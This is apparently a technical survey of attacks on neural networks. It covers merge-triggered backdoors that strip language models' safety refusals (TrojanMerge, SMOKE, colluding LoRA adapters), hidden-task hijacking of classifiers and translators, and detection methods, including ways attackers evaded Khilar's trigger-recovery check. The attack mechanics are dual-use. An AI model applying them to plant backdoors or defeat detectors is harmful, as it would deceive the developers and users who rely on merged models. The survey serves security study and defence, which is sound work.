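BadMerging and RogueMerge produce models whose backdoors already work before the merge, so a tester who knew the trigger could find the backdoors. A merge can also create harmful behaviour that none of the contributed models shows alone, even when the input contains the trigger.

In a toy example, a harmful effect appears only when its strength in the weights reaches 1. An attacker publishes two models that each have a strength of 0.8, so both behave normally on their own. If a user adds the two task vectors at full strength, the merged model reaches 1.6 and the effect appears, but averaging them keeps the strength at 0.8. The attack works only if the two merging coefficients add up to at least 1.25, about twice their usual total of 0.6 in task arithmetic.

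An attacker can get around averaging by hiding a stronger effect in each model behind a mask that disappears in the merge. Suppose each model carries 1.2, but the effect stays hidden while the mask is larger than 1 in either direction. One model has a mask of +2 and the other a mask of −2, so they cancel out:

| | Model A alone | Model B alone | Added | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength without masks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
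| Harmful? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Strength with masks | 1.2 (mask +2) | 1.2 (mask −2) | 2.4 (mask 0) | 1.2 (mask 0) |
| Harmful? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MergeBackdoor, an attack of this general kind. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TrojanMerge, which targets a language model's safety training. Both attacks require the attacker to supply more than one model, whereas SMOKE, presented in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), requires only one.

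| Attack | Models the attacker must supply | Trigger needed? | What the merged model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MergeBackdoor | Two or more | Yes | Chooses the target class |
| TrojanMerge | Two or more | No | Answers harmful requests |
| SMOKE | One | Yes | Answers harmful requests |

Strictly speaking, TrojanMerge isn't a backdoor, because the merged model is unsafe for everyone who uses it.

### MergeBackdoor

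In MergeBackdoor, an attack by Wang and colleagues, the attacker trains the models together. Each model learns to give triggered inputs their correct labels when used alone, while the merged model learns to give the same inputs the target label.

The experiments covered image classifiers, BERT text classifiers and two language models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral, across 12 datasets. One experiment merged a classifier of everyday photographs with one of handwritten digits. The merging methods were averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, which deletes a random share of each task vector's entries and enlarges the rest to compensate.

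Before merging, every model's attack success rate (ASR) was no better than random guessing, but after merging it rose to nearly 100%. Wang and colleagues report that clean accuracy was comparable to that of normally trained models both before and after the merge.

The backdoor also worked when the merge included clean models from other people. Changing the merging settings did little to stop it, because the attack success rate stayed high at every setting where the merged model still did its normal tasks well.

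### TrojanMerge

TrojanMerge changes weights directly. The attacker works out a change ΔW that would make a model stop refusing harmful requests, then splits it into two components whose sum is 2ΔW. They subtract one component from each model. If U₁ and U₂ are the original weights, averaging the altered models gives

½(U₁ − ΔU₁) + ½(U₂ − ΔU₂) = ½(U₁ + U₂) − ΔW

The merged model therefore gets the whole harmful change, even though averaging halves each component. To keep the separate models safe, the attacker chooses components that change the size of a layer's response to harmful requests but barely change its direction.

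Li and colleagues tested pairs of models from three families. Each pair had a chat model with safety training and a model tuned to follow instructions. The table shows how many of 520 harmful requests got a harmful answer before and after the attacker altered the models.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 3.1% → 26.3% | 1.0% → 23.3% | 25.0% → 23.1% |
| Instruction model alone | 8.1% → 29.0% | 1.9% → 3.1% | 21.9% → 26.2% |
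| Both merged by task arithmetic | 1.9% → 71.9% | 3.1% → 81.0% | 24.0% → 85.4% |

Three of the four Llama models don't fit Li and colleagues' description of the separate models as about as safe as the originals. The altered Llama 2 chat model scored 26.3% and the original 3.1%, a difference that anyone comparing the two would notice. Without the original, the score might not look suspicious, since a clean Mistral model scored 25.0%.

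The altered models were also less capable. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell by 5.3 to 16.0 percentage points. The Mistral chat model had the largest drop, from 64.1% to 48.1%. The merged models scored 7.0 to 9.9 points below clean merges.

The attack also worked with DARE, TIES and with KnOTS, which aligns the models' weight changes before combining them. The share of harmful answers ranged from 60.6% for Llama 2 with KnOTS to 88.1% for Llama 3 with TIES. These figures are probably higher than a typical user would see, because Li and colleagues searched for the most harmful value of any merging setting they didn't specify.

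### Colluding adapters

An attacker may be able to avoid TrojanMerge's loss of ability. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, trained two LoRA adapters together, one for Shakespearean style and one for mathematics. Each adapter learned to refuse harmful requests when used alone and to answer them, without any trigger, when the other was present.

Llama3-8B answered 5.6% of the harmful requests in one benchmark without an adapter, 0.9% with the style adapter and 1.6% with the mathematics adapter. With both adapters added at full strength, it answered 60.5%. Its MMLU score fell only slightly, from 67.76% to 67.40%, and each adapter improved the model's predictions on text from that adapter's specialty.

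The harm depended on combining the right two adapters. When Ding combined each adapter with an unrelated one for programming, the model answered 16.4% and 4.3% of the requests, compared with 16.0% for the programming adapter alone. Testing an adapter in combination with a few randomly chosen others would therefore probably miss the problem.

### SMOKE

SMOKE needs only one malicious model, which the attacker advertises as a safety specialist. As in RogueMerge, the attacker trains it on simulated merges with interference chosen to damage the backdoor. But SMOKE also trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the trigger before it is merged. The merged model should refuse harmful requests only when the trigger is absent.

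Chen and colleagues tested SMOKE on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3.5-9B. They used task arithmetic, TIES and DARE to merge each malicious model with one or two specialist models made by other people. Alone, the malicious models refused all 120 test requests, with and without the trigger. After merging, the attack success rate was between 85.8% and 95.8%. Clean merges answered at most 6.7% of the same requests.

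Those scores count any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. When a language model judged whether the answers were harmful, the ASR was between 71.7% and 85.8%. When requests lacked the trigger, the judge found no harmful answers from the merged Qwen models. However, it found that one Gemma merge gave harmful answers to as many as 33.3% of requests, so that merge might have failed an ordinary safety test.

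The malicious Llama model scored lower than its base model on programming (60.1% against 69.4%) and on multilingual questions (49.75% against 56.75%). Adding it to a merge of a programming model and a multilingual model lowered the programming score from 78.3% to 71.6%. But it raised the merge's safety score from 73.75% to 83.33%, because the safety test didn't contain the trigger. A developer who wanted a safer model might well accept the lower programming score.

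### Why a merge can push a model over the edge

Chen and colleagues also give a theorem about where such models must lie. Think of all possible settings of a model's weights as points in a space. In the safe region, the model reliably refuses harmful requests that contain the trigger. Merging moves the attacker's model by some shift ν:

θ(merged) = θ(attacker) + ν

The shift caused by merging includes the other models' task vectors and any shrinking of the attacker's own. Let ρ be the shift's maximum length. According to the theorem, a merge can move at least one point in the safe region out of it, and every such point lies within ρ of the boundary.

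To pass tests alone and fail after a merge, a model must already be close to the threshold at which it becomes unsafe. Suppose a model has a single weight and is safe when that weight is below 10, and the merge adds 0.5. A weight of 9.7 is safe alone but becomes 10.2 after the merge, which is unsafe. A weight of 9 becomes 9.5, which is still safe.

The theorem assumes that the loss for safe answers changes smoothly with the weights and that some weight settings are unsafe. It also assumes a point on the boundary of the safe region where the gradient g of this loss isn't zero, and a possible merge shift ν with g · ν > 0, so the shift points out of the safe region. The proof picks a point just inside the safe region, close to that boundary point. Adding the merge shift then moves the model across the boundary.

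This argument works for a sufficiently short shift, but a longer one needs a further assumption. A positive inner product guarantees only that the first small step past the boundary is unsafe, and a longer shift could pass through the unsafe region into another safe one.

Even with that assumption, the theorem only shows that such models exist. It doesn't provide a way to find the boundary or predict the user's merge, and it covers one shift at a time, whereas a practical attack must work for many. It also doesn't guarantee that the merged model will refuse requests that lack the trigger or remain useful.

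An attacker needs a specialised method to make these models, but not much computing power. When Chen and colleagues trained on random merge shifts instead of the most obstructive ones, the attack success rate after merging was at most 12.5%. Training with the full method took between 52 and 100 minutes on four data-centre GPUs.

Being close to the boundary also makes a model fragile. Rounding the malicious Llama model's weights to 8 bits raised its ASR from 0% to 91.7% without any merge. The rounded model also answered 72.5% of harmful requests without the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could still have found the problem. A short round of ordinary fine-tuning didn't activate the backdoor.

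### Would the right merge happen?

All these attacks require the merged models to share a base model, which is realistic because people usually merge models that do. Chen and colleagues counted more than 160 merged models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone.

The coefficients are a bigger obstacle. In most of their tests, Chen and colleagues added every task vector at full strength. The table compares this with averaging when the malicious model is merged with up to six others.

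| Models in the merge | ASR when averaged | ASR at full strength | Harmful requests answered without the trigger, at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.7% | 95.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 95.0% | 24.2% |
| 7 | 0% | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The attack worked well when three models were averaged, each with a weight of 0.33, but mostly failed with four or more, each with a weight of 0.25 or less. The usual task-arithmetic coefficient of 0.3 falls between these weights. Merging seven models at full strength removed the safety training even without the trigger, so a careful developer would probably not release the result.

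TrojanMerge also depends on the coefficients. When Li and colleagues scaled down the combined task vector, the attack had little effect at a factor of 0.4 or below and became much stronger at around 0.6. With two equally weighted models, a factor of 0.6 gives each a coefficient of 0.3. Unequal weights also weakened the attack. Giving one Mistral model 90% of the weight reduced the share of harmful answers from 85.4% to 46.9%.

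Users merge in both ways. The merging tool from PaddlePaddle, an open machine-learning framework, splits the weight evenly by default. But the weights a user chooses don't have to add up to 1, so a user can also add every task vector at full strength.

The attack also requires the user to choose the attacker's models, and people usually pick models for what they can do. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Japanese mathematics model, which its developers built from community models chosen for their Japanese and mathematical abilities. Users would probably choose a clean model over a TrojanMerge model that had lost 16 points on MMLU. Ding's adapters and the MergeBackdoor models wouldn't have this disadvantage.

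An attack that needs two models is much less likely to succeed if users choose them independently. If each has a 5% chance of being picked, the chance of both being picked is only 0.25%. But Ding points out that the attacker can publish them as a matching set and recommend using them together. SMOKE avoids the problem because the partner models can be other people's.

### Testing the merge itself

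Users need to test the merged model even if each component passes its own tests. Chen and colleagues found that two backdoor detectors missed the malicious models when tested alone but flagged the merged ones. A set of ordinary harmful requests would be enough to reveal the problem with TrojanMerge and Ding's adapters, because there is no trigger to guess. With MergeBackdoor and SMOKE, a merged model can pass such a test and still be backdoored.

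A bad score doesn't prove that someone tampered with a component. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports that plain merging can weaken a model's refusals without any attacker. Removing one component at a time and retesting can show which models the problem depends on, although if two models collude, removing either one would make the problem disappear.

A site with 10,000 adapters would have nearly 50 million pairs to check, before counting larger combinations or different coefficients. A user only has to test the merge they plan to deploy, but has to retest it after changing a component, a coefficient or the precision of the weights.

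## Model hijacking, in which a trained model is made to do a second task

In model hijacking, the attacker wants the model to answer the attacker's own questions correctly, so a test for wrong or harmful outputs won't reveal the attack. Salem and colleagues say the attacker may want free computing power or may want the model's owner to take the blame for an illicit service. In 2021, hosting a model on Google's cloud in Europe cost between $0.11 and $2.44 an hour, or roughly $960 to $21,400 a year. To incriminate the owner, the attacker could, for example, make a harmless image classifier secretly recognise faces in pornographic films or sort people by sexuality from photographs of their faces. *Vera Verto* (2024), which shows how to hide a language task in an image classifier, treats blame falling on the owner as the main threat.

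The attacker has to send queries to the finished model, so a model that only its owner's staff can reach is a poor target.

### Translating the answers

To read handwritten digits with a CIFAR-10 classifier, an attacker could pair the labels like this:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | airplane | car | bird | cat | deer | dog | frog | horse | ship | truck |

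The attacker can match the second task's classes to the model's original labels in any way, as long as the matching is consistent. For example, they label every handwritten 3 "cat", every 8 "ship" and so on, and get these images into the training data. Once the model is in use, if it answers "cat" for a handwritten digit, the attacker reads that as 3.

Plain digits would look out of place among photographs of birds and trucks, so the attacker has to disguise them. Salem and colleagues set four requirements for a successful attack:

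1. The model does its official task about as well as a clean model, or better.
2. The planted images look like the rest of the training data.
3. The model classifies the attacker's disguised images correctly.
4. The model does little better than guessing on the same images without the disguise.

The fourth requirement makes the attack harder to discover, because someone who happens to submit a plain digit gets a meaningless answer.

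### The Camouflager

Salem and colleagues disguise the images with a neural network they call the Camouflager. One encoder compresses a photograph like those in the victim's dataset, and a second encoder compresses the attacker's digit. A decoder then builds a new image from both results, which should look like the photograph to a person but resemble the digit to a classifier.

Let x_o be the photograph, x_h the attacker's image and x_c the disguised result. Let F(x) be the features that an ordinary pre-trained network computes for an image x. In the Chameleon attack, the attacker trains the Camouflager to minimise

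‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute differences. The first term, the visual loss, is small if the result looks like the photograph. The second, the semantic loss, is small if its features match those of the attacker's image. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's network, but must run the Camouflager again on every image they later submit.

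Chameleon works best when the two kinds of image are very different. For more similar ones, the Adverse Chameleon attack also rewards features that differ from the photograph's:

‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖ − ‖F(x_c) − F(x_o)‖

Suppose there is only one feature, with a value of 4 for the photograph and 6 for the attacker's image. Moving the disguised image's feature from 5 to 6 lowers the semantic loss by 1. The extra term also falls by 1, so the attacker's features now have twice as much influence relative to the visual loss.

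### How well the disguised images worked

The experiments used digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The face task had eight labels, one for each combination of three yes-or-no traits: heavy make-up, a slightly open mouth and a smile. In each test, the attacker added up to 40,000 disguised images to the training data. The table also shows the accuracy on the attacker's task when the attacker didn't disguise the images.

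| Official task | Attacker's task | Attack | Attacker's task, disguised | Attacker's task, undisguised | Official task, clean → hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Digits | Chameleon | 99% | 99.5% | 89.7% → 89.2% |
| Faces | Digits | Chameleon | 99.5% | 99.7% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | Adverse Chameleon | 73.7% | 80.0% | 89.7% → 85.9% |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | Adverse Chameleon | 58.6% | 86.8% | 80.4% → 84.2% |

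The hijacked models classified plain digits correctly about 10% of the time, which is chance. On faces, the basic Chameleon attack reached 65.7%, so the extra term helped. The paper's detailed results give 56.8% instead of 58.6% for the last row. The two rows with faces as the official task are hard to interpret because Salem and colleagues don't explain how they mapped ten digits or ten kinds of photograph to eight labels.

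An attacker needs far more poisoned data to hijack a model than to plant a backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 40,000 disguised images made up 44% of the training set. For digits, 10,000 images, or 17%, worked just as well, but halving the face images to 20,000 cut accuracy on faces from 73.7% to 63.2%. Turner and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 75 images. The difference makes sense, because a hijacker has to teach the model a whole new task rather than one simple rule.

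This much poison should be easy to find. When 17% of the images are disguised, someone who opens 20 at random has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that the disguise leaves unnatural marks. The labels should look wrong too, because the attacker pairs digits with photographs at random. A disguised 3 may look like a ship but have the label "cat". Salem and colleagues compared only the images when they tested the disguise, and found that it reduced the average distance between a planted image and the closest real one from 0.93 to 0.51.

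### Hijacking through a small synthetic dataset

An attacker who supplies the whole dataset can hijack a model with far fewer images. Dataset distillation compresses a large dataset into a small synthetic one that trains a model almost as well, and people share these distilled datasets to save computing time. In *Osmosis Distillation*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid a second task in a distilled dataset.

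One hijacking attack disguises the attacker's images much as Salem and colleagues did, then cuts the results into patches and keeps the most realistic ones. It combines four patches into each synthetic image and adjusts the images until training on them changes a model's weights in nearly the same way as training on the full disguised set.

With 50 synthetic images per class, the hijacked models were more than 96% accurate on attackers' tasks with ten classes and more than 64% accurate on tasks with 100. Their accuracy on the official task was within 1.52 percentage points of models trained on a clean distilled dataset. But distillation itself lowered accuracy. One hijacked model was only about 68% accurate on CIFAR-10, so its owner would have accepted a weak classifier in exchange for quick training.

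### Ditto

A hijacker can also hide answers in the wording of generated text. *Two-in-One* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2023) presented Ditto, an attack that makes an English-to-German translator classify the text it translates. The attacker might submit a film review, receive a German translation, and work out from its wording whether the review was positive.

The signal comes from stopwords, which are very common words such as "auch" (also) and "aber" (but). The attacker divides 232 German stopwords into two sets, one for positive reviews and one for negative. They then translate English reviews with a public translator and edit the German to contain more words from the set that matches the review's sentiment. A language model suggests replacements and insertions that fit the sentence. The attacker scores each candidate by adding its similarity to the original translation to the share of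 its words in that set. They keep the best candidate and repeat, then plant the English reviews and edited translations in the training data.

To read an answer, the attacker adds up the weights of the stopwords in the model's translation:

weight of a word = 1 − (its number of appearances ÷ appearances of all stopwords)

If a translation contains two positive words weighted 0.99 and 0.97 and one negative word weighted 0.90, the positive set has the higher total, 1.96 to 0.90. The attacker's input is an ordinary English sentence, with no trigger or disguise.

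The table compares hijacked models with a model fine-tuned openly for the same classification task.

| Official task | Attacker's task | Classes | Hijacked model | Openly fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 84.63% | 94.38% |
| Translation | Sentiment of tweets | 3 | 55.34% | 69.14% |
| Translation | Topic of news articles | 4 | 93.30% | 95.10% |
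| Summarising news | Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 89.68% | 94.38% |
| Continuing a text | Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 67.48% | 94.38% |

The attack barely affected ordinary translation. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, the clean translator scored 28.47 and the one hijacked for film reviews scored 28.16. Text continuation probably gave the worst result because the model can write almost anything, so the attacker has less control over its words.

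Si and colleagues planted 63,450 film reviews among about 4.5 million translation pairs, a share of roughly 1.4%. They report the share as 0.0139%, apparently because they added a percentage sign to the fraction 0.0139. With a tenth as many reviews, the accuracy was 52.87%, barely better than chance.

The edits also changed about 55% of the tokens in the planted translations of film reviews. In one planted summary, a character's wife became "his then wife, whom becomes an slave". Si and colleagues argue that such mistakes wouldn't stand out in text collected from the web, which already contains many errors. That may be true of a very large crawl, but it is less convincing for a small dataset that someone has checked.

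### CAMH and the limit on classes

In the basic attack, a model with ten labels can return only ten answers. Salem and colleagues tried to overcome this limit by grouping the attacker's classes and querying the model twice, once for the group and once for the class within it. Accuracy fell below 30%.

*CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit by using all of the model's scores instead of just the winning label. The attacker trains the model, either as a contractor or for publication, and adds an extra layer that turns its scores into answers to the attacker's task. The attacker keeps this layer and releases the rest of the model.

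A toy model with only two labels shows how the scores can carry more than two answers:

| Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | What an ordinary user sees | What the attacker reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Cat | Stop sign |
| 6 | 0 | Cat | Speed limit |
| 0 | 1 | Dog | Give way |
| 0 | 6 | Dog | No entry |

He and colleagues also add a fixed pattern of noise to the attacker's images and optimise the pattern during training to make the second task easier. The images don't need a convincing disguise because the model's eventual owner never sees the training data.

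In one test, the official task was to read house numbers, with ten classes, and the attacker's task was to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The hijacked model was 85% as accurate on the signs as a clean model trained for them, for an accuracy of about 79%. It kept 98.62% of its accuracy on house numbers. When the official task was reading handwritten digits, the attack did worse on the same signs but still reached more than 60% of a clean model's accuracy.

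The extra layer adds little when the two tasks have the same number of classes. For a digit classifier hijacked to read house numbers, CAMH reached 94.67% of a clean model's accuracy, compared with 92.23% without the layer or the noise. An owner who returns only the predicted label would withhold the scores CAMH needs, and the earlier limit on the number of classes would apply again.

### HijackFL

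In federated learning, many parties train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of them, they train it on their own data, and the server averages their changes. One malicious participant has little influence, because the honest participants' changes soon dilute any poisoned contribution.

*Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents HijackFL, an attack that does not tamper with the model. The attacker trains honestly and uses their copy of the model to compute a "cloak" for each class in their own task. A cloak is a pattern that the attacker blends with an image in equal parts.

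The cloak for the digit 3 might push a 3 towards the label "horse" and every other digit towards "truck", a label the attacker reserves to mean "wrong cloak". To classify an unknown digit, the attacker submits it with each cloak in turn. If the model outputs "horse" with the cloak for 3 and "truck" with all the others, the digit is a 3. A CIFAR-10 model has ten labels, and reserving one leaves nine for the attacker's task, so Li and colleagues used nine of the ten digits.

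HijackFL was tested in a simulation with 50 participants and 200 training rounds, with the cloaks computed at round 150. On the final ResNet-18 model, it was 92.75% accurate on digits, while versions of the older poisoning attacks reached only around 10%. On traffic signs, it was 75.45% accurate. A smaller network, MobileNet-V2, was harder to hijack, with accuracies of 59.03% on digits and 50.60% on signs. Performance on the official task didn't drop, because the attacker had changed nothing in the model.

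### Hijacking without poisoned data

HijackFL resembles adversarial reprogramming, which Elsayed and colleagues introduced in 2018. As Salem and colleagues describe it, the attacker embeds a small image, such as a handwritten digit, in a larger optimised pattern that makes an unmodified model classify the small image. The attacker needs access to the model's weights to compute the pattern. Every query contains the same pattern, so an owner who discovers it can easily block it. Disguised images from the Camouflager do not share a fixed pattern. HijackFL needs a different cloak for each class. When Li and colleagues tried a single cloak for all nine digits, accuracy fell from 92.75% to 12.46%.

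*SnatchML* (2024) describes a way to hijack a model without poisoning its training data, so checking the data for poison would not reveal the attack. It exploits what the model learns in ordinary training. A model trained to recognise emotions also learns details that distinguish one face from another, so its outputs can help identify people. The attacker may even be the model's owner, who could build a permitted emotion detector and secretly use it to identify people.

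Some attacks are called "hijacking" but don't give the model a second task. Merge Hijacking, for instance, is a backdoor attack. *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CleanSheet, an attack that makes a clean model put almost any image in a class the attacker chooses. The attacker trains several stand-in models on data like the victim's and searches for a pattern containing the features those models associate with the target class. For elephants, these would be ears, tusks and a trunk.

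The pattern worked on 98.7% of CIFAR-10 images on average, and on 70.3% of ImageNet images. Fine-tuning eight of the CIFAR-10 models on clean data left the success rate between about 88% and 92%. The models had not been tampered with, so fine-tuning had nothing to remove, and a model that no longer responded to those features would be bad at recognising the class.

### Defences against hijacking

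Most of the defences that researchers have tried clean up or reject suspicious inputs. Those that stopped the attacker's task also badly damaged the official one:

| Attack | Defence | Attacker's task | Official task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, digits | Autoencoder that removes noise | 99% → 11.1% | Down 37.2 points |
| Adverse Chameleon, faces | Autoencoder that removes noise | 73.7% → 18.4% | Down 41.6 points |
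| CAMH, house numbers | Autoencoder that removes noise | 91.82% → 69.75% | 90.82% → 35.65% |
| CAMH, house numbers | Median filter | 91.82% → 90.10% | 90.82% → 88.81% |
| HijackFL, digits | Feature squeezing, strict | 92.75% → 12.23% | 88.03% → 57.36% |
| HijackFL, digits | Feature squeezing, lenient | 92.75% → 89.34% | 88.03% → 86.41% |

Feature squeezing simplifies an input and rejects it if the model's answer changes too much. Li and colleagues had more success with a check designed for HijackFL. The check looks for a group of queries in which one image has very different features from the rest. It cut the hijacking task's accuracy on digits to 11.64% without affecting the official task. But an attacker could send the cloaked versions at different times, mixed in with ordinary queries.

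Defences built for backdoors did no better. Si and colleagues used ONION to screen the training translations for unlikely words. At the setting with the fewest false alarms, it caught 77.2% of the planted sentences but also flagged 51.1% of the clean ones. Shi and colleagues tried STRIP, which blends an input with other images and checks whether the model's output stays suspiciously stable. It could not distinguish their poisoned images from clean ones. Adding noise during training, as differentially private methods do, stopped the attack only at levels that also ruined the model for its official task.

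### Whether a hijack survives fine-tuning or merging

No study appears to have measured how well a hijacked model still does the attacker's task after being fine-tuned on clean data or merged with other models.

The closest evidence comes from the poisoning attacks that Li and colleagues compared with HijackFL. The attacker submitted poisoned updates at round 150, and by round 200 the final models were only 5% to 22% accurate on the attacker's task. Averaging with honest updates and 50 more rounds of clean training could both have contributed to this low accuracy. Shi and colleagues instead mixed real images into their synthetic dataset before training. Their attack weakened only slightly when up to half of the data was real, but sharply once the real share passed 70%.

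The gradient formula for backdoors should also apply to hijacking, with the loss on the attacker's task replacing the backdoor loss. A hijack may be more fragile than a backdoor, since the model has to distinguish ten or more classes instead of producing one output. But a second task that relies on the same features as the official one could survive clean training, which would preserve those features.

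### Why hijack a model that takes requests?

In 2021, a typical public model did one job, so anyone who wanted it to do another had to add the second task by poisoning its training data. General-purpose models now sort reviews or read digits on request, so there is little point in poisoning a translator with 63,450 film reviews to get 85% accuracy on such a task. The small classifiers in these experiments are also cheap to run, so an attacker would save little money by using someone else's model.

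Hijacking still offers secrecy. A provider may refuse a request to identify a stranger's face, or keep a record of it, but a hijacked classifier's log contains only an ordinary-looking picture and the answer "cat". An attacker who can poison the training data of a general-purpose model, though, would probably prefer a backdoor that turns off refusals. Such a backdoor allows many forbidden tasks at once, and Souly and colleagues needed only a few dozen examples to create one.

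The risk that an owner will be blamed for a hijacked model's illicit service doesn't depend on how many tasks the model can do, but it may be smaller than Salem and colleagues suggest. The service works only with the attacker's Camouflager and table of labels, so the owner could reasonably argue that someone else built it. Misuse by the owner, as in *SnatchML*, is a more lasting concern wherever the law permits one use of a model and forbids another.

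For AI agents, "hijacking" now often has a different meaning. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) uses the word for an agent that acts outside its assigned task because of something it read, such as a file or a message from another agent. A poisoned log might lead an agent fixing one project to open files in another project that its user also has permission to read. The attacker gets a general-purpose model to work for them without changing its training data or weights.

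## Testing a model for a backdoor

The tests someone can run on a model depend on how much access they have to it. A customer of a hosted service sees only the model's answers, while someone who has downloaded the weights can also examine its internals or compare it with other models.

| What the tester has | What they can do |
|---|---|
| The model's answers and the probabilities behind them | Search for the attacker's output, or compare the answers with those of known backdoored models |
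| The weights as well | Search for a trigger, or watch how the model processes suspicious text |
| A trusted model of a similar kind as well | Compare how the two models process the same text |
| The exact base model as well | Compare the weights directly |

Testers should examine the exact version they plan to deploy, since a backdoor may not respond to its trigger until the model is fine-tuned or merged with another. If the model will control an agent, testing it in a chat window isn't enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a trigger can depend on the agent's tools, its memory or the files it reads.

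### Provenance and the original weights

The easiest check is to find out where the model file came from. Many developers publish a checksum, a short code computed from the whole file, and changing even one weight would change the code. If a user's copy gives the same checksum, nobody has altered it since the developer published it. The original model could still contain a backdoor, for instance from poisoned training data.

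The check has to cover every step in the model file's history. Someone who fine-tunes, merges or quantises a clean model can add a backdoor, and so can the service that distributes it. A clean test result for the base model therefore doesn't show that a quantised copy uploaded by a stranger is free of backdoors.

A user who has the original weights can subtract them from the suspect's and see where the changes are. For each neuron, let w be the list of its weights:

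relative change = ‖w(suspect) − w(original)‖ ÷ ‖w(original)‖

Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to most neurons, so the few that an attack such as Lazarus changes heavily stand out. Suppose fine-tuning has changed nearly all of a layer's 12,000 similarly sized neurons by about 1%, but an attacker has overwritten seven, changing them by 150%. Those seven account for about 93% of the layer's total squared change and would top any list of its neurons sorted by relative change.

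Poisoned fine-tuning is much harder to detect this way because it spreads the backdoor over the same weights as the legitimate training. The subtraction also does not reveal a backdoor already in the original model.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar showed that a more careful comparison can sometimes recover part of a trigger from a poisoned model without running it. The tester needs the base model and about six clean models fine-tuned from it, possibly for other tasks. They subtract one clean model's weights from the suspect model's. Then, for every token in the vocabulary, they multiply this difference by the base model's internal representation of the token. A large result means the suspect model's fine-tuning changed how it responds to that token.

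The raw results are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own usual value:

score = (result for the suspect − average for clean models) ÷ standard deviation for clean models

With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

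| Token | Suspect | Clean average | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "ledger" | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

"The" has the larger raw result, but only "ledger" is unusual for this model.

Khilar fixed the method in advance and then tested it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger every time. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The training data also paired decoys such as "Quartz tally:" with honest answers, so the method was not just picking out any unusual opening. In a separate test on three backdoors, it found all three triggers with the standardised scores and none with the raw results.

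An attacker who knows the method can evade it. When Khilar added a penalty on the trigger's result to the attacker's training, the method missed both backdoors tested. Their attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change. Leaving the first 13 layers untrained and then filling them with random noise worked just as well. In the penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examines, so a longer list of candidates might have caught it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms a longer list would cause.

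None of the models had more than half a billion parameters, and backdoors may be harder to detect in larger ones. Khilar cites another detector that uses only weights. Its AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

### Searching class by class

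Without a trusted model for comparison, the tester can look for the trigger itself. *Neural Cleanse* (2019) does this for image classifiers, using the weights and some clean images. For each class in turn, it searches for a pattern δ and a mask m that minimise

(loss for classifying the altered images as that class) + λ × (sum of the mask's entries)

The first term is small if the pattern makes the model assign almost any image to the class, and the second is small if the pattern covers little of the image. Getting a clean model to classify every image as a bird usually takes a large change. If "bird" is an attacker's target, a pattern about the size of the real trigger is enough, so the mask for that class should be unusually small.

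To decide what counts as unusual, the tester uses the median mask size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median:

score = |mask size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Medians are useful here because one extreme class hardly affects them.

Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes of 30, 85, 90, 92, 99, 101, 108, 110, 112 and 120. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10. The class with a mask of 30 scores 70 ÷ (1.4826 × 10), or about 4.7, which is above the usual threshold of 2. The class with a mask of 120 scores 1.3, and a large mask would not be suspicious anyway.

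A threshold of 2 is fairly low for a model with many classes. If mask sizes in clean models followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of classes would fall that far below the median by chance, and a clean model with 43 classes would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Some classes also have small natural triggers, such as the tennis ball in ImageNet. So the tester should look at the pattern and run the same search on a clean model if they can get one.

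The search can also miss backdoors. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts images from each class to a different class, so no small pattern sends every image to the same class. The tester could search every pair of classes, but ten classes would take 90 searches instead of ten. A mask also poorly describes a trigger that warps the whole image. Hijacked models would probably pass the test too, because the attacker's images are spread over many labels.

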